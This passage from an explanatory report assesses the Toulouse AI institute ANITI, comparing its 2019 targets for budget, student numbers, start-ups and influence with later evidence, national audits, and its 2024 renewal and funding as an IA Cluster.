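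Some of these arrangements may date from after the institute's founding. The June 2019 slides already mention an innovation and business committee, which was to help create start-ups, and a committee of that name still exists. No published evidence shows that the equal balance between academics and companies was in place in 2019, though it would have suited an institute that needed a third of its budget from industry.

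### Opening in autumn 2019

ANITI started work in September 2019, and on 24 and 25 October it held a robotics workshop in Toulouse with PRAIRIE, the Paris institute. The French AI news site ActuIA counts the workshop among the first joint events of the 3IA network.

The ANR wanted each institute to have one building that embodied it, but ANITI spread its researchers over three sites in Toulouse: the university's Maison de la Recherche et de la Valorisation, the B612 building, and LAAS.

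## The founding targets for money, students and start-ups, and what became of them

ANITI published its founding targets when it won the label in April 2019. Most were due in 2023, when the first four years of state funding would end. The call required some of these targets of every institute, and ANITI chose the others itself.

| Target in April 2019 | Origin |
|---|---|
| Budget of 100 million euros over four years | ANITI's own total, under the call's rule on shares |
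| Twice as many AI students by 2023 | Required of every institute |
| More courses for people already in work | Required, but ANITI gave no number |
| About 100 start-ups by 2023 | The call required a numerical target, and ANITI chose the figure |
| Progress towards equal numbers of women and men in AI courses | Apparently ANITI's own |
| Toulouse among the world leaders in AI | ANITI's own, echoing the national aim |

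### The budget

The French government put 75 million euros from PIA3 into the four institutes. Partners' contributions were meant to bring the total to at least 225 million. An equal split would have given each institute about 19 million from the state and 56 million in all.

ANITI aimed for 100 million, or 25 million a year, above the 10 to 20 million a year suggested in the call. The target included 24 million from the Occitanie region and 4 million from Toulouse Métropole, the metropolitan authority, neither of which could count towards the required thirds. Without these two contributions, the target was 72 million, or 18 million a year, which is within the suggested range.

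Toulouse Tech Transfer, which helps bring public research to market, was to provide another 4 million. ANITI's June 2019 brochure, *New major hub for artificial intelligence*, lists up to 1 million a year from it for early-stage start-ups, or up to 4 million over four years.

Even 72 million was ambitious. The state could pay at most a third, or 24 million, which is more than an equal share of the 75 million. So either ANITI expected a larger grant than the average institute, or its partners had to pay more than two thirds.

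Checking whether the target was met would require accounts of what each partner contributed, including the value of staff and equipment on loan. No such accounts have turned up, nor has the amount of the ANR's first grant to ANITI (project ANR-19-PI3A-0004). In 2025 ANITI still listed its budget as 100 million on its website, apparently repeating the original plan.

The nearest figure, from ActuIA's report on the institutes' first results, is a total budget of 251.5 million euros for the whole network, above the government's minimum. If ANITI's share were 100 million, it would have had 40% of the money but only 24 of the 149 chairs. The total therefore probably excludes some regional money or is based on a smaller budget for ANITI. ActuIA doesn't break the total down by institute or separate money received from money promised.

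Université de Toulouse's 2024 press release, *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l'État*, gives a budget of 70 million without stating the period. That is close to 72 million, but the same list of key figures includes 19 chairs and eight programmes, which belong to the institute's second phase. The 70 million is therefore not good evidence of what ANITI received in its first phase.

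### Students

The best student numbers come from EFELIA, a school of AI that the four institutes set up together. In *EFELIA*, Soulé-Dupuy (2023), the school's head in Toulouse, gave enrolments by level and by how central AI was to the course. The totals below are sums of her figures.

| Students in Toulouse | September 2018 | September 2020 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's level, core AI | 332 | 725 | 800 |
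| Master's level, integration of AI | 485 | 866 | 950 |
| Master's level, applications | 437 | 700 | 900 |
| Third year, AI specialists | 0 | 158 | 200 |
| Second and third year, users of AI | 722 | 850 | 1,100 |
| **Total** | **1,976** | **3,299** | **3,950** |

Doubling the 2018 total would have taken 3,952 students, so by this count ANITI was two students short with a year left. But the 2022 numbers are all round and may be estimates. Soulé-Dupuy gives no figures for 2023, and those for 2024 are projections.

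Whether this is a success depends on who counts as an AI student. The number of students specialising in AI at master's level more than doubled, from 817 to 1,750. The number using AI in another subject, such as biology, economics or law, rose by 73%, and these students still made up half the total in 2022.

Some of the growth may also have come from adding AI to existing courses. By January 2023 ANITI had given its label to 52 programmes, but 31 of them only contained some approved modules. Soulé-Dupuy lists 18 programmes as new, eight of which Toulouse's universities and schools had created from scratch since 2019.

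Université de Toulouse announced in 2024 that ANITI had doubled the number of people trained in AI between 2019 and 2023, and put the number of students trained at more than 4,000. If that is an annual figure, it is double the number for September 2018, but twice the 2,249 students of September 2019 would be about 4,500. The claim is therefore plausible if "2019" means the academic year that ended in 2019, but harder to support if it means the year ANITI opened.

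The other institutes measured their progress differently, so it is hard to tell which site did best. Grenoble counted graduates and, according to ActuIA, exceeded its goal of doubling the number from 700 in 2018 to 1,400 in 2022. Nice reported a 33% rise in students over two years.

The increase in Toulouse is more impressive because the state did little to pay for it. The government had planned to spend 128 million euros nationally on AI courses below the doctorate but committed none of it, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office. The 3IA grants could not pay for courses either.

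### Courses for employees and the share of women

ANITI promised a single catalogue of continuing education, with courses suited to large manufacturers, digital firms and other employers. By January 2023 Soulé-Dupuy counted 25 courses, 15 of them new, from beginner to expert level. This count does not show how many employees took them.

ANITI had also wanted more students to combine study with paid work. By 2023 this was possible in 80% of the master's programmes and 90% of the engineering tracks. Soulé-Dupuy gives no earlier percentages.

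Measuring progress towards equal numbers of women and men requires the share of women on AI courses in both 2019 and 2023. Neither figure has been found, and ANITI had set no target percentage.

### Start-ups

On the available evidence, ANITI missed its start-up target by a wide margin. It had wanted to prompt students, academics and people in industry to create about a hundred companies by 2023. The Cour des comptes found that the four institutes together had proposed six AI start-ups, and three were created. Even if all three were in Toulouse, ANITI would have reached about 3% of its target.

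The two numbers may not measure the same thing. The auditors counted projects that the institutes had proposed, whereas ANITI's wording could cover a company that a student or an Airbus engineer founded after some contact with the institute. No list of such companies has turned up. The university's 2024 press release gives totals for ANITI's publications, software libraries and students, but not for start-ups.

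The target was also very high for an institute whose main work was research. Inria's Startup Studio, a national programme devoted to creating companies, supported 160 projects between 2020 and 2024 and produced just over 60 start-ups. ANITI aimed to produce more start-ups than that from one city in about the same time.

### World leadership

ANITI didn't define what would make Toulouse a world leader in AI, so nobody can say whether it succeeded. The rankings that the auditors cite compare countries, so they are of little use for judging Toulouse. In one of them, the Global AI Index, France rose from thirteenth place in 2024 to fifth in 2025.

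By May 2024, ANITI had reported more than 1,200 scientific publications and over 30 open-source software libraries. Its researchers also worked on ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning. The standard is better evidence of international influence than the number of papers, because aircraft makers and safety authorities outside France can use it.

### Reviews and audits

ActuIA's report on the first results includes no verdict from the jury's planned two-year review, and it is unclear whether the review changed any grants.

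The Cour des comptes first audited the strategy in April 2023. The audit covered research and higher education, which had most of the funding, according to *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI. Summarising that audit in 2025, the Cour credited the emphasis on research with keeping France from falling behind, and the institutes with starting to organise a field that France had not treated as a separate discipline.

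In 2023 the auditors mainly criticised the four years of funding as too short to have a lasting effect, especially compared with the support for similar German centres. They also wanted closer cooperation between the centres and clearer roles for those inside and outside the 3IA network.

They also found that the state had gradually stopped tracking indicators of progress. They recommended a shared set of objectives and indicators, which the state adopted only in 2024, after the 3IA institutes' first four years. This may be one reason it is hard to find out what became of ANITI's targets.

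In 2025 the Cour also questioned how the state had chosen the institutes. It argued that the jury had focused more on the proposed projects than on the strength of the institutions behind them, which may have led it to reject a university as important as Paris-Saclay. The Cour also considered that, because the institutes were not properly under way until 2021, the research directions approved in 2019 risked becoming obsolete.

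The second criticism applies only partly to Toulouse. ANITI did not anticipate the rise of generative AI in its 2019 programme, and later added a programme on it. But the institute's central problem, showing that a learned system is safe enough for an aircraft, remained after the technology changed.

The auditors also judged that France had attracted fewer foreign AI researchers than it had hoped. People they interviewed blamed low salaries and the lack of help with settling in, two problems Villani had proposed to address in 2018. Only 8% of the network's 150 chairs were international. At ANITI, four of the 24 founding chairs, or about 17%, went to researchers from foreign institutions, which is a higher share if the Cour used a similar definition.

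The institutes' future was uncertain at the end of their first term. In April 2023, a member of parliament asked the research minister what would become of the Nice institute (Pradal, 2023). The Cour called the eventual move to a new scheme "long and erratic". It attributed part of the delay to the state's wish to evaluate the bids rigorously, which involved several exchanges with the bidders. It also noted that the government had provided bridging money to keep the institutes running.

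### Renewal as an IA Cluster

ANITI and the other three institutes submitted their bids for the successor scheme, IA Cluster, on 28 September 2023. Stuart Russell, a member of the 2019 jury, co-chaired the evaluation committee with Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing. Five more of the committee's 16 members had served on the first jury. Unlike that jury, the committee included someone from the aerospace industry, Juliette Mattioli of Thales, an ANITI partner. The ANR barred members from discussing any bid in which they had a conflict of interest.

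The committee had three members report separately on each project and sent every bidder eight questions before a 75-minute hearing. After the hearings on 30 October 2023, it approved two of the four institutes' projects and asked the other two institutes to change the scale of theirs, which it approved in December. The ANR doesn't name the two that had to make changes, so it is unclear whether Toulouse was one of them.

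All the successful bidders then had to answer further questions because the state had cut the scheme's budget to 360 million euros, from 500 million according to the ANR or 450 million according to the Cour. The state also shortened the projects from seven years to five, despite the auditors' complaint that four had been too short.

President Macron announced the new label on 21 May 2024, and the prime minister signed the funding decision on 4 November. Université de Toulouse presented the label as proof of ANITI's relevance, but it is limited proof because the state renewed all four institutes.

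The state granted ANITI 20 million euros, compared with 75 million for the Paris institute and 70 million for the Grenoble institute. In 2018 the jury had given Toulouse the same grade as Paris and a higher grade than Grenoble. The ANR's account of the evaluation does not explain the amounts.

Private funding is also surprisingly low for a bid built on links with industry. The Cour des comptes puts ANITI's private co-funding rate at 20%, the minimum the scheme allowed and the lowest of the nine clusters. It doesn't explain how it calculated the rates, but two are over 200%, so they cannot all be shares of a total budget.

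ANITI's own forecast looks quite different. Gratton and Redon (2024), in *A center of excellence in Trustworthy AI*, planned a second-phase budget of 90 million euros:

| Source | Millions of euros |
|---|---|
| Companies (target) | 30 |
| ANR | 20 |
| Universities and research bodies | 20 |
| Occitanie region (target) | 10 |
| Other | 10 |

Companies would pay a third of this if they met the target. The Cour may have counted only firm pledges, which would explain the gap. The 90 million is planned for a new period with a different mix of contributors, so comparing it with the 100 million of 2019 would not show whether ANITI had grown or shrunk.

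Serge Gratton, who had become scientific director in 2023, headed the project, and by November 2024 Romaric Redon was director of operations. The second phase has 19 chairs, fewer than the founding 24, but 37 researchers lead them because some are shared. Some chairs are "industrial" and cover subjects such as certification and energy networks.

The official launch took place on 7 July 2025, almost six years after ANITI first opened. The Comue de Toulouse's *Toulouse lance le Cluster IA ANITI* (2025), a press release from the grouping of universities that runs the institute, counts 17 courses and more than 500 master's students a year in trustworthy AI. These students are a narrower group than the almost 4,000 students of 2022, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a fall. The Comue wants to double their number too, but gives no date.

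Nationally, the nine clusters aim to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The ANR planned to measure their first results in 2026.

By autumn 2026 ANITI had more than 60 partners, according to its home page, *Pôle majeur de l'intelligence artificielle*. On 9 October it held a session on how the software company Linagora had trained Luciole, a family of open-source language models. Health, which ANITI had dropped as a field of application in 2019, had returned as a research programme with money from the Occitanie region. The programme opened its fourth call for master's internships in October.
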